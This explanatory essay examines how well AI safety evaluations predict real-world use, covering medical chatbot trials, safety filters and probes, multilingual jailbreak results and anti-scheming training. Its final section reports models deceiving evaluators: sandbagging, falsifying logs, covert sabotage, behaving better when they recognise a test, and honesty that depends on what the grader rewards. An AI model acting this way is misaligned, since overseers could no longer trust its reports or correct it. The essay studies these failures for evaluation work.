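The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and models have improved a lot since. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether their users would benefit. Newer models might ask better follow-up questions, which could recover much of what users leave out, as a doctor does when taking a history. They might also give one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. Both changes are plausible, but an exam score would not measure either.

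Some tests of newer systems leave out the untrained users who caused the difficulty. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared three AI systems that consult by video with three family doctors, over 20 scenarios. One of the systems used an OpenAI model from August 2025. Ten resident doctors played the patients. Because they know which symptoms matter and what the medical terms mean, the test can measure how well the systems handle a consultation, but not how much information is lost when a frightened person with no training describes the problem.

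The Oxford participants were not patients either. They were paid £2.25 to take part and read their symptoms from a page. Someone in real pain might try harder, or might panic and leave out more. The scenarios also covered mostly common conditions, which people may recognise without help, and a chatbot could be more useful for a rare one. However, Raman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Abaluck and colleagues that found a similar result in a different setting. Health workers with a language model's help preferred the notes it produced, but they became no better at deciding which patients to test for illnesses such as malaria.

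### The same answer for different people

In the Oxford trial, everyone with the same scenario had the same medical history, so a single answer could be right for all of them. Outside a trial, people can ask the same question in the same words and need different answers. Advice to eat much less is reasonable for many overweight adults but could seriously harm someone with a history of anorexia.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, examined how much a safety score depends on who the user is. They wrote 48 questions about health and personal finance, modelled on Reddit posts, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice invented profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, taking account of debt, isolation, chronic illness and similar difficulties, and the researchers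 kept 72 of them. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with a particular profile.

The answers scored about 5, which the scale calls safe, for a generic user and 5 to 6 for users of low vulnerability. For users of medium vulnerability, the financial advice scored about the same as for a generic user, and the health advice scored a point lower. For highly vulnerable users, both kinds of advice from all three models scored 3, "somewhat unsafe".

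An average over users can hide this. Suppose 90% of a product's users have low vulnerability and get advice that scores 5.5, while the other 10% are highly vulnerable and get advice that scores 3. The average is 5.25, above the generic score of 5, even though the advice is unsafe for one user in ten. Reweighting by topic, as in the benchmark example with ordinary and manipulative inputs, would not reveal the problem, because both groups of users ask the same questions.

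Users might close the gap by describing their circumstances. To test this, the researchers added one, three or five facts from each profile to the question. For each theme, they had asked 100 regular users of language models which facts they would be most likely to mention, and ten professionals which facts mattered most for safe advice. The two groups largely agreed. Adding five facts raised the score for highly vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4, but about a point of the gap remained. Scores did not differ significantly between the users' list and the professionals' list.

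The main weakness is that the researchers did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts, and o3 may be too cautious about people with many troubles. The results for the low-vulnerability profiles are somewhat reassuring, since they show that including a profile does not automatically lower the score. Kempermann and colleagues also point out that the pattern was the same for three models and two subjects, but o3 rated all of them, so any bias it has would appear in every comparison. The size of the gap is therefore very uncertain. It is much easier to believe that a generic rating overlooks some danger to vulnerable people, because that follows from how advice works.

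### Refusals and longer conversations

A developer worried about such users could train a model to refuse more questions. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's recommendations based on its own experience of testing, advises against judging safety by how often a model refuses. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but would leave a suicidal person without support or any direction towards human help. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company regards a bare refusal to talk to someone in crisis as a failure in itself. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

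Anthropic also considers single prompts an inadequate test, because people can obtain harmful information step by step. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who disguises a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question seems innocent, and only the whole conversation shows that the user wants to target vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore has another model play the user and react to each reply, and it fails the tested model if any reply is inappropriate.

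Failing a conversation for a single bad reply makes the score depend on the conversation's length. If a model gives a bad reply 2 percent of the time and each reply is independent of the others, it will fail 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent, of conversations with ten replies. With 30 replies, it will fail about 45 percent. In practice, replies are not independent, since a model that has given one bad reply may be more likely to give another, but longer conversations still give it more chances to fail. The failure rate from this test applies to a product only if the product's users have conversations of similar length.

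The Oxford results are also a reason for caution about simulated users, because the simulated patients did much better than the real people and predicted their results poorly. A simulated scammer could do better or worse than a real one, because it may be more patient or less inventive. Replaying real conversations through a new model avoids inventing users, but the recorded user can't react to the new replies. Anthropic recommends checking AI raters against human experts, which Kempermann and colleagues did not do, and simulated users need the same check against real users.

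### Choosing candidates and justifying release

At the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues argued that developers of clinical AI should use benchmarks only to find promising models, and never to justify deploying one. Their paper, *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, points out that many systems with high accuracy on past data failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark scores brought clinical benefits. In an earlier version, they claimed that benchmarks "fundamentally cannot" establish readiness. In the conference version, they say that benchmarks often tell us very little about it. This is easier to defend, because the Oxford trial shows that some well-known tests failed to predict one outcome but can't show that every possible test would fail.

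The tools that helped patients despite modest scores also somewhat weaken the case for the paper's own advice, because a developer who keeps only the top scorers would discard them before any trial. It is safer to use benchmarks only to rule out models that lack basic medical knowledge, and to choose among the rest by testing them with people.

The most convincing defenders of benchmarks accept much of this criticism. Raman and colleagues call benchmarks necessary but insufficient. Their analysis suggests that better ones could close about half of the gap in the Oxford study, because a benchmark with patients' own wording and several turns of conversation would have predicted 64 percent instead of 95. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can and should test whether a medical benchmark measures the real task it is meant to represent. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health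 AI* (2025) recommends reporting results separately for different medical skills instead of averaging them, so that buyers can check the skills that matter for their intended use.

These improvements are worthwhile, but 64 percent is still nearly twice the 34 percent that people using the chatbots achieved. The most important finding is that people did better without the chatbots. Even a benchmark that predicted the 34 percent exactly would not have shown this, because the comparison requires a control group.

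Benchmarks are also faster than trials. Raman and colleagues say benchmarks give researchers a stable goal, so they can try many versions of a model and see which do better. No developer could run a trial for each version. More realistic tests are also noisier. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that widening a test from a model to a whole system adds many more sources of variation.

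Choosing what to measure in a trial is difficult. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that deaths matter most but have many causes besides the model, while outcomes that are easier to trace to the model mean less to patients. The Oxford researchers chose outcomes of the second kind, which made their trial cheap. They paid the 1,298 participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, though the doctors' and researchers' time would have cost much more. They collected the data in less than eight weeks. A company about to offer health advice to millions of people can afford a trial like that before each major release, even if it relies on benchmarks in between.

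## Safety filters across languages and products

Developers of the most capable models use both training and safety filters to prevent harmful answers. A safety filter is a classifier that reads a model's inputs, outputs or internal activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes text) and blocks or flags some of them. A filter that reads text is often a second language model, known as a guard model. A filter that reads activations is called a probe. A probe can be very small, and it takes almost no extra compute to run because the main model has already computed the activations.

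Like Epic's sepsis alarm, a filter usually acts when a score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed harm (harmful messages the filter lets through) but increases false alarms (harmless messages it blocks or flags).

### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose a filter misses 10 percent of harmful messages and flags 1 percent of harmless ones. About 99 percent of its alerts will be correct on a benchmark with as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, but only about 1 percent will be correct in a product where one message in 10,000 is harmful.

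| | Harmful | Harmless | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced benchmark | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 10 | 99% |
| Product | 100 | 999,900 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Product, false-alarm rate cut to 0.1% | 100 | 999,900 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

The calculation is the same as for the sepsis alarm, but harmful requests are usually much rarer than sepsis, which affected several patients in a hundred. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009 percent for half of this product's alerts to be correct.

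A small benchmark can't show that a filter's false alarm rate is as low as 0.01 percent. If a filter raises no false alarms on a set of harmless prompts, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. Ruling out a rate above 0.01 percent takes about 30,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

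### Longer inputs at Google

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind tested the probes itself, on test sets built to imitate production traffic. The researchers trained most of the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short. They then tested the probes on other kinds of input, including prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, which they made by adding whole codebases to short requests.

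The table compares the attention probe, a standard design, with a version also trained on long inputs and with the new design the researchers selected.

| | Attention probe | Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks, short | 10.0% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, long | 87.9% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Missed attacks, several turns | 35.9% | 29.3% | 26.3% |
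| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 10.1% | 7.0% | 6.7% |

The attention probe missed one short attack in ten and almost nine long ones in ten. Its false-alarm rate on long prompts was the best of the three, but only because it hardly ever flagged a long prompt. (The paper's text says that this design triggers too often on long inputs, but its own results show the reverse.)

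The failure follows from how the probe combines its scores. It scores every token and takes a weighted average, with larger weights for tokens that seem relevant. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score +5, all other tokens score −1, and a harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of any other. With 900 other tokens, the average is

(100 × 1,000 × 5 − 900) / (100 × 1,000 + 900) = 4.9,

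and the probe flags the prompt. With 900,000 other tokens, it is

(100 × 1,000 × 5 − 900,000) / (100 × 1,000 + 900,000) = −0.4,

and the request gets through, although its own tokens score exactly what they did before.

A probe that takes the highest score instead of an average avoids this dilution, but a longer prompt is more likely to contain a harmless token with a high score. One such design caught all the long attacks but raised false alarms on 82 percent of ordinary long prompts. As a compromise, the selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so one odd token matters less and a short harmful passage still stands out.

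Training on long inputs worked about as well, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit into the processors' memory. Neither remedy helped much with multi-turn conversations, where the selected probe still missed a quarter of the attacks. The training set contained only 41 such attacks, which may partly explain this. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a filter on its own, missed 13.5 percent of the multi-turn attacks.

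Changing the product mattered far less than changing the prompt length. Thirteen probes trained on ordinary traffic from one Google product were tested on coding prompts from another, and all had false-alarm rates between 0.1 and 1.9 percent on the short prompts. That test set had 33,132 prompts, enough to measure such rates well. The subject of the prompts mattered more than the product. Harmless security questions, which experts chose because they resemble attacks, set off the selected probe 6.7 percent of the time, about ten times as often as ordinary prompts. A company that builds a tool for security engineers should therefore expect more false alarms than the rate for ordinary traffic suggests, but not necessarily 6.7 percent, because its users will also ask many questions that don't resemble attacks.

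Even a rate of 0.7 percent would produce about 7,000 false alarms in a million messages. Kramár and colleagues reduce the problem by using the probe for clear cases and passing the uncertain ones, fewer than a tenth, to a language model. This combination had a lower error than either filter alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

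### Anthropic's refusals in tests and in production

Anthropic's filters allow a more direct comparison of test and use because the company has published both false-alarm limits for test prompts and refusal rates from real traffic. These figures also come from the developer. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained filters on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The rules concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

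The first prototype filter refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because the researchers had prioritized preventing harm. An improved version refused about 1.74 percent. Another version, whose rules covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000. A filter's false-alarm rate thus depends partly on how many subjects its rules cover, so the rate for one set of rules is weak evidence of the rate for a broader set.

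The researchers had chosen the thresholds for the chemical-weapons filter to keep false alarms on test prompts within set limits. They allowed at most 0.5 additional points on multi-turn WildChat conversations, 5 percent on single WildChat prompts, and 5 additional points on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The result on real conversations was 0.38, close to the first limit and far below the other two. Someone who knew only that the filter met its OR-Bench limit might have expected a refusal rate more than ten times too high.

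*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system. This time the researchers set thresholds so that a filter would refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, then recorded the share of production queries each system refused.

| System | Set to refuse on WildChat | Refused in production |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rebuilt version of the earlier design | 0.1% | 0.073% |
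| One filter that reads question and answer together | 0.1% | 0.038% |
| Two filters in sequence | 0.1% (second filter alone) | 0.036% |
| Final system, a probe followed by a filter | – | 0.050% |

Refusal rates on WildChat were of the same order of magnitude as those in production and, if anything, higher. But the first two systems had the same rate on WildChat, and one refused nearly twice as much as the other in production. Part of that difference could come from the traffic, because the first three production rates each cover a system's first week in use, and the mix of questions may have differed between those weeks. The final rate covers December 2025, when the system ran silently on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, as hospitals can run a sepsis alarm before they turn on the alerts.

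Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 percent with the earlier 0.38 percent and call the improvement dramatic. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the earlier figure counts conversations and the later one counts queries. A filter that independently refuses 0.05 percent of queries would interrupt about 0.4 percent of eight-query conversations. The rules and the protected models also differ. The final system cut refusals by about a third compared with Anthropic's rebuilt version of the earlier design, but it refused slightly more than the two systems in between. Its main advantages over those two are that it uses a small fraction of the compute and resisted attacks better in Anthropic's tests.

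The production rates include correct refusals, so they set an upper limit on false alarms as a share of traffic. Most of the refusals could still be false alarms. If one query in 100,000 were harmful, at most one in 50 of the final system's refusals could be correct. Production figures don't give the rate of missed harm either, because nobody reviews everything a filter lets through, so developers still depend on tests to estimate it.

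An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues report that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other filters did, although they had set all of them to the same rate on WildChat. If scientific questions made up 1 percent of traffic and half of all false alarms, an overall false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent would mean a rate of 2.5 percent on scientific questions. The published average would then be useless to the operator of a chemistry tutoring service.

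### Safeguards in ten languages

A product may also have users who write in languages that its developer hardly tested. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes and similar bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, France and several other members of an international network. The participants gave the same prompts in ten languages to two freely downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The exercise ran up to February 2025, so its results do not describe current models. It tested the models' own safeguards, without a separate filter.

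Native speakers judged whether each answer was acceptable. The average acceptability rate across all languages was 85.1 percent for one model and 73.7 percent for the other (the report does not specify which is which). Rates were generally slightly lower in other languages than in English, but by no more than about 10 to 15 points. The choice of model mattered roughly as much as the choice of language. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points within a single category of harm.

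The average gap combines differences in both directions. Overall scores in French and English differed by only about a point. But both models scored 6 to 8 points higher in French on one set of questions about private information, and 8 to 10 points lower on resisting attempts to override their instructions. Resistance to such attempts was the weakest category in most languages. In the Japanese team's tests, these attempts succeeded against one model 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English, and against the other model 33 percent of the time in Japanese and 23 percent in English.

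It isn't always clear what a score for a language measures. On one set of Japanese prompts, 62 percent of the answers were in English. One model answered half of its Cantonese prompts entirely in English and most of the rest in Mandarin. The French team found answers that counted as acceptable only because the model had misunderstood the question, so a more fluent model might have scored worse on the same prompts.

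The annotators' standards also varied. The guidelines let them accept some answers that gave harmful details along with a warning, and the Cantonese annotator followed the guidelines but doubted they were right. Annotators in other languages often rejected such answers. Several languages had only one or two annotators, and the main results come from a single run. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 percent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, which leaves up to a fifth to differences between annotators.

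### How far to trust an automated grader

Human annotation in ten languages is expensive, and most developers would rather have another language model do the grading. In the joint exercise, a third model graded every answer, and its grades differed from the human ones more than 5 percent of the time in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 percent, followed by Telugu at 15.0 percent and Mandarin at 10.6 percent. Korean, French and Farsi were between 6.7 and 8.9 percent.

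These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what the grader and humans disagreed about. The French team found that the grader agreed with humans 97 percent of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, but less often on whether it was a refusal. Errors about refusals matter less for a safety score.

The Japanese team published full counts for 400 answers from each model, and they show a more serious problem. The grader passed 40 of the 81 answers from the first model that humans found unacceptable, and 19 of the 30 from the second. It never rejected an answer that the humans had accepted. Agreement between the grader and the humans was high, at 90 and 95 percent, only because most of the answers were acceptable. The grader ranked the models correctly but badly understated their rates of unacceptable answers, at 10 and 3 percent compared with the humans' 20 and 7.5 percent.

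A developer might try to correct for this by dividing the second model's measured failure rate, 2.75 percent, by 0.51, the share of the first model's unacceptable answers that the grader caught. The result, 5.4 percent, is still well below the actual rate of 7.5 percent. Chance could explain the difference, since the second model gave only 30 unacceptable answers, but the correction is clearly imprecise even within one language.

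Applying the correction to another language would be riskier still, because the grader's mistakes differed between languages. In Japanese it overlooked many refusals, and in Farsi it tended to miss them unless they came at the start of an answer. In Kiswahili it counted more answers as refusals than the humans did and rejected some answers that the humans considered safe. In one Farsi example, it rejected a story about a man with an Afghan name who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but accepted an equivalent story in English about a man with a Western name. The most common error across languages was accepting answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful details.

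The agreement may also be inflated. According to the Japanese team, annotators could see the grader's verdict and the model's identity while they worked, and people who see a verdict first are more likely to agree with it.

A newer study of South Asian languages, *IndicSafe* (2026), compared verdicts by OpenAI's GPT-4o with those of 18 bilingual annotators on a sample of 3,000 answers. It reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement expected by chance:

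kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. *IndicSafe* reports an average of 0.64 across types of harm and 0.63 across languages, and concludes that the grader aligned well with humans. But the Japanese counts for the first model give a kappa of 0.62, and the grader there missed half of the unacceptable answers. *IndicSafe* sorted answers into four categories instead of two, so its grader may make different kinds of errors. Still, a grader with a kappa in the low 0.60s can miss much of the harm it is supposed to count, so anyone relying on one also needs to know what share of the harmful answers it catches in each language.

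### Guard models on new prompts

Buyers of a guard model often have only its public benchmark scores to judge it by. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared several guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones that the researchers wrote. Qwen3Guard-8B scored highest on the public prompts, at 91.0 percent, but only 33.8 percent on the new ones. With 145 prompts, the 95% interval for the second figure runs from about 26 to 42 percent, so chance can't explain the drop. Every model did worse on the new prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped the least, by 6.5 points, although its overall scores were lower.

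The guard models may have done better on the public prompts because the models, or the people who tuned them, had already seen those prompts. The new prompts may also have been harder. According to the study, the public prompts are openly harmful and easy to recognise by their wording, while the harm in the new ones depends on context. Because the prompts differ in both familiarity and difficulty, the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Testing new prompts that were as blunt as the public ones would have separated them.

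If the guard model had memorised the public prompts, an operator could learn little from its score on them about how it would perform in any product. If the new prompts were only harder, the public score might still hold for users who make blunt requests, and the expected score for a product would depend on its mix of blunt and indirect requests, as in the earlier reweighting example. With half of each, Qwen3Guard-8B would score about 62 percent. Operators seldom know that mix, because their filters tend to miss indirect requests. They can measure false alarms much more easily, by running the filter silently on their own traffic and having people check a sample of what it flags.

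## Training against covert actions: results across test environments

Developers also train models to behave better, which, unlike adding a filter, changes the model itself. They can test such training more cleanly than anyone can test a school programme, because they can run the same model with and without the training in the same environments. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, did this in 2025. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, and tested them in more than 180 environments. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the study is now useful mainly for its method.

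The two organisations were worried about scheming, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing a different agenda. The models of the time had no coherent long-term plans of this kind, so the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. In one test, o3 graded a transcript of itself sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose, after learning that a model caught sandbagging would not be released. In rare cases it concluded that nobody could check its reasoning and reported that the transcript showed no sandbagging.

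### How the training worked

The researchers wrote a short set of principles. The first forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to refuse and report the problem if it can't comply, and rule out excuses such as serving the greater good.

*Can you just train models not to scheme?*, by Apollo's chief executive (Hobbhahn, 2025), explains how the models learned the principles. The models first attempted tasks with the principles in their input, writing out their reasoning before they acted. The researchers kept the attempts in which a model acted honestly and cited the principles as its reason. They trained the models on these attempts with the principles removed from the input, so that the models had to recall them unprompted. They then used reinforcement learning on similar tasks, rewarding honest actions. They did not reward the reasoning, because a model might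 then learn to write whatever the grader scored highly.

The training tasks covered only one kind of covert action. The model couldn't complete any of them without secretly breaking a rule it had been given. The right response was to refuse and say why. A model could have earned full marks by refusing everything, so the researchers added nearly identical tasks that it could complete honestly.

After training, the models almost never broke a rule covertly in these environments. The 26 test evaluations covered a wider range of behavior, including sabotage, sandbagging and cheating on a task's scoring, in settings from software engineering to corporate offices and games. OpenAI says that different researchers built the tests independently, using different methods. However, Apollo both built the training environments and led the evaluations, and the two teams shared all the data. The tests may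 therefore have resembled the training more than an outside operator's product would.

### The averages and the spread behind them

The table shows the average covert action rates that Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports for the 26 evaluations, and the result of a separate OpenAI test called Chat Deception.

| | Before training | After training | Share removed |
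|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 26 evaluations | 13% | 0.4% | 97% |
| o4-mini, 26 evaluations | 8.7% | 0.3% | 97% |
| Chat Deception | 31.4% | 14.2% | 55% |

Chat Deception consists of conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, with prompts that might tempt a model to deceive, for example by claiming to have improved a user's code when it hasn't. For o3, the deception rate fell by 17.2 percentage points, compared with a 12.6-point drop in the 26 evaluations, but almost half of the deception remained. OpenAI warns that the two tests measure different things in different ways, and says it does not fully understand why the relative reduction was smaller in Chat Deception.

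How the researchers counted covert actions may have contributed. In the 26 evaluations, people read the model's reasoning behind every flagged action and counted only the actions where the model clearly meant to deceive. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser count would roughly double the rates. If the rates doubled both before and after training, the proportional reduction would stay the same. But if the training also made the models less likely to write down an intention to deceive, the strict count would overstate the improvement.

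If all 26 evaluations count equally, an average of 0.4 percent could mean a rate of 10.4 percent in one and zero in the other 25. In some of the remaining failures, the model reasoned as if it had never seen the principles, and in others it cited them and then deceived anyway. Very rarely, it invented a principle, such as one telling it to lie. These failures matter more than their frequency suggests, because an operator who relies on the model to follow its principles gets no warning when it doesn't.

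Misbehavior rates before this training also differed widely between environments. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) reports rates for o3 as released in two of them. In Log Falsification, where a model has recorded values above a permitted limit and can avoid penalties by falsifying its logs, o3 misbehaved 0.7 percent of the time. In Sandbagging QA, where a model learns that scoring well on a quiz will have consequences such as the removal of its abilities, the rate was 10.8 percent. Training against covert actions could therefore lower o3's rate in Log Falsification by at most 0.7 percentage points.

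The same post shows that training can have opposite effects in different environments. It compares the released o3 with a late checkpoint saved before any safety training. From the checkpoint to the released model, misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent in Log Falsification but rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent in Sandbagging QA. The average of the two fell from 48 to 6 percent, which hides the sixfold increase in Sandbagging QA, so developers should publish results for each environment. These changes came from o3's ordinary training, so they don't show that the anti-scheming training made anything worse.

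A small change within one environment can affect results almost as much as a change of environment. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, from Apollo Research, compares GPT-5 with a "helpful-only" version that lacks the usual safety training. In Log Falsification, the helpful-only version reported false values 93 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the ordinary version. When the instructions also told the model that nothing except its goal mattered, the rates rose to 99 and 21 percent. Safety training therefore reduced deception by about 97 percent under the first wording and 79 percent under the second. An operator who writes forceful instructions may never find out that they made the safety training less effective.

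Averages of this kind also depend on definitions. When Apollo Research adopted a stricter definition of deception in one environment, an impossible coding task, GPT-5's rate there fell from 57 to 2.1 percent. If all 24 environments in that set count equally, this change alone lowered GPT-5's average by 2.3 percentage points, and the average after the change was only 2.46 percent. In the same set, o3 averaged 5.12 percent, well below its 13 percent in the anti-scheming study. Both o3 figures depend on which environments the testers chose and what they counted, so neither is its general rate of deception.

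### How much came from recognising the test

In training, the models could have learned to be honest, or to notice when someone was testing their honesty and behave well then. Either habit could have carried over to the 26 evaluations, but only honesty would help in a product.

After the training, both models stated more often in their reasoning that they were being tested. The share of samples with such statements rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 percent for o4-mini. The researchers counted only clear statements, such as a remark that the task might be a test of alignment, so the models could have recognized tests more often than these figures show.

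To find out whether recognising a test changes o3's behaviour, the researchers edited its reasoning. When they removed the mention of a test from samples that contained one and let the model continue, the rate of covert action rose from 13 to 24 percent. Inserting such a mention into reasoning that had none lowered the rate from 24 to 18 percent. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the mention themselves and kept the task the same.

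The figures allow a rough estimate of how much recognition contributed. If recognising a test lowers the rate by 11 points, the larger of the two effects, the increase in stated awareness accounts for

(0.045 − 0.023) × 11 = 0.24 points

of o3's reduction of 12.6 points, or about 2 percent of it. The same calculation for o4-mini gives 0.5 of 8.4 points, or 6 percent, assuming that recognition affects both models equally.

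Unstated recognition could add a lot to this. Suppose o3 never recognised a test before training and always did afterwards. The edits cut the rate of covert action by between a quarter (from 24 to 18) and just under a half (from 24 to 13), so recognising every test would have lowered o3's average from 13 percent to between 7 and 10 percent. Something else would have to explain the rest of the fall, to 0.4 percent. Hobbhahn also thinks awareness very likely can't explain the whole reduction.

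That estimate assumes that recognizing a test affects the trained model as much as it affected the model in the experiment. If the training taught o3 to be honest specifically when it suspects a test, the effect could be far larger. Deleting a sentence about a test also doesn't guarantee that the model stops treating the task as a test. The experiment therefore shows that recognition contributed to the low rates, but it can't set a firm upper limit on how much.

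In Apollo Research's tests of GPT-5, samples in which the model mentioned an alignment test contained fewer covert actions. Apollo first took this as a sign that GPT-5 behaved better when it recognised a test, but withdrew that interpretation after a reanalysis traced the pattern to differences between environments. Some environments had more test awareness and less deception than others, but within most of them the two were unrelated. In one environment, GPT-5 was more likely to deceive when it mentioned a test, apparently because it thought harder about the ethical conflict in those samples.

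### Further training and later models

Developers rarely stop training a model once they have made it safer, and a customer may train it again for a special purpose. To simulate this, the researchers trained the safer o4-mini further, mainly on coding, using more than 100 times the computing power of the anti-scheming training. Its rate of covert action rose from 0.3 to 0.8 percent, still far below the 8.7 percent measured before the anti-scheming training. The share of samples in which it cited the principles fell from 81.5 to 65.8 percent, and it began to treat them more as suggestions. Most of the reduction in covert action lasted, though the test covered only one model and one kind of further training.

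In a harder test, the researchers first trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of covertly sabotaging its successor, GPT-5, though they never gave it access to the real GPT-5. This also made the model more likely to take covert actions unrelated to the goal. The anti-scheming training then suppressed most of the sabotage, and in some of the remaining cases the model openly announced what it was doing, which is much easier for developers to deal with. The researchers still found situations in which the model sabotaged GPT-5 in secret. They also had not taught the model to resist the anti-scheming training, whereas a model that really was scheming might resist it.

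Later work gives more reason to worry about what such training teaches. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's honesty depends on what it thinks its grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other the two preferences are swapped. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

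| o3 checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewards completion | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint could score very well on an honesty test only because it believed the grader wanted honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account, reports the same effect in Log Falsification, one of the environments from the 2025 study. Neither checkpoint had received any safety training, so the results don't show that the anti-scheming training produced this kind of conditional honesty, but they make that explanation more plausible. Højmark and colleagues also cite a finding from the 2025 study that makes it more plausible: the training generalised significantly worse when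 the model was more aware of its graders.

Models have also become more likely to recognize that they are being tested. In an OpenAI training run that included no safety training, stated awareness in these tests rose from 2.0 to 20.6 percent. Hobbhahn gives a figure of 54 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Apollo's strictest measure and says he can no longer trust the model's results. In a comment on OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol, quoted by the news outlet Forkast, Apollo cautions that a lower figure could mean either less awareness or awareness that is harder for evaluators to see.

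Comparisons between successive models provide little evidence about this technique, because the models differ in many other ways. GPT-5 deceived about half as often as o3 in Apollo's tests, but among other changes, OpenAI had trained it to admit its limits when a task is impossible. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol poses a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. This is limited reassurance about one model, and a developer can't use it to decide whether to apply the 2025 training to another.

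Newer models may also make the 2025 counting method less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Researchers who count only deceptions that are explicit in a model's reasoning would therefore find fewer in Astra than in Sol, even if the two models behaved the same way. In an update six days after publication, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

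### What an operator can expect

The direction of the effect is the best-supported part of the 2025 result. The average rate of covert actions fell in both models on tests unlike the training tasks, and deception also fell in conversations modelled on real use. Other things being equal, this is a reason for operators to choose a model with this training over one without it.

The size of the effect is much harder to carry over. If a product's untrained model deceives users in 2 percent of tasks, training that removes the same share of deception as in o3's 26 evaluations would leave 0.06 percent. Removing only the share seen in Chat Deception would leave 0.9 percent, about fifteen times as much. Chat Deception is the better guide for a chat product because its prompts are closer to what users type, but it is a single test with prompts chosen to provoke deception. For an agent that controls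 accounts and files, both figures may be far off.

An operator usually can't obtain the model from before the training, so it can't measure the training's effect at its own site. It can measure the covert actions that remain by having people check whether the work was done in a random sample of tasks that the model reported as finished. This would miss subtler deceptions, but it doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning, and it covers work that nobody designed as a test.

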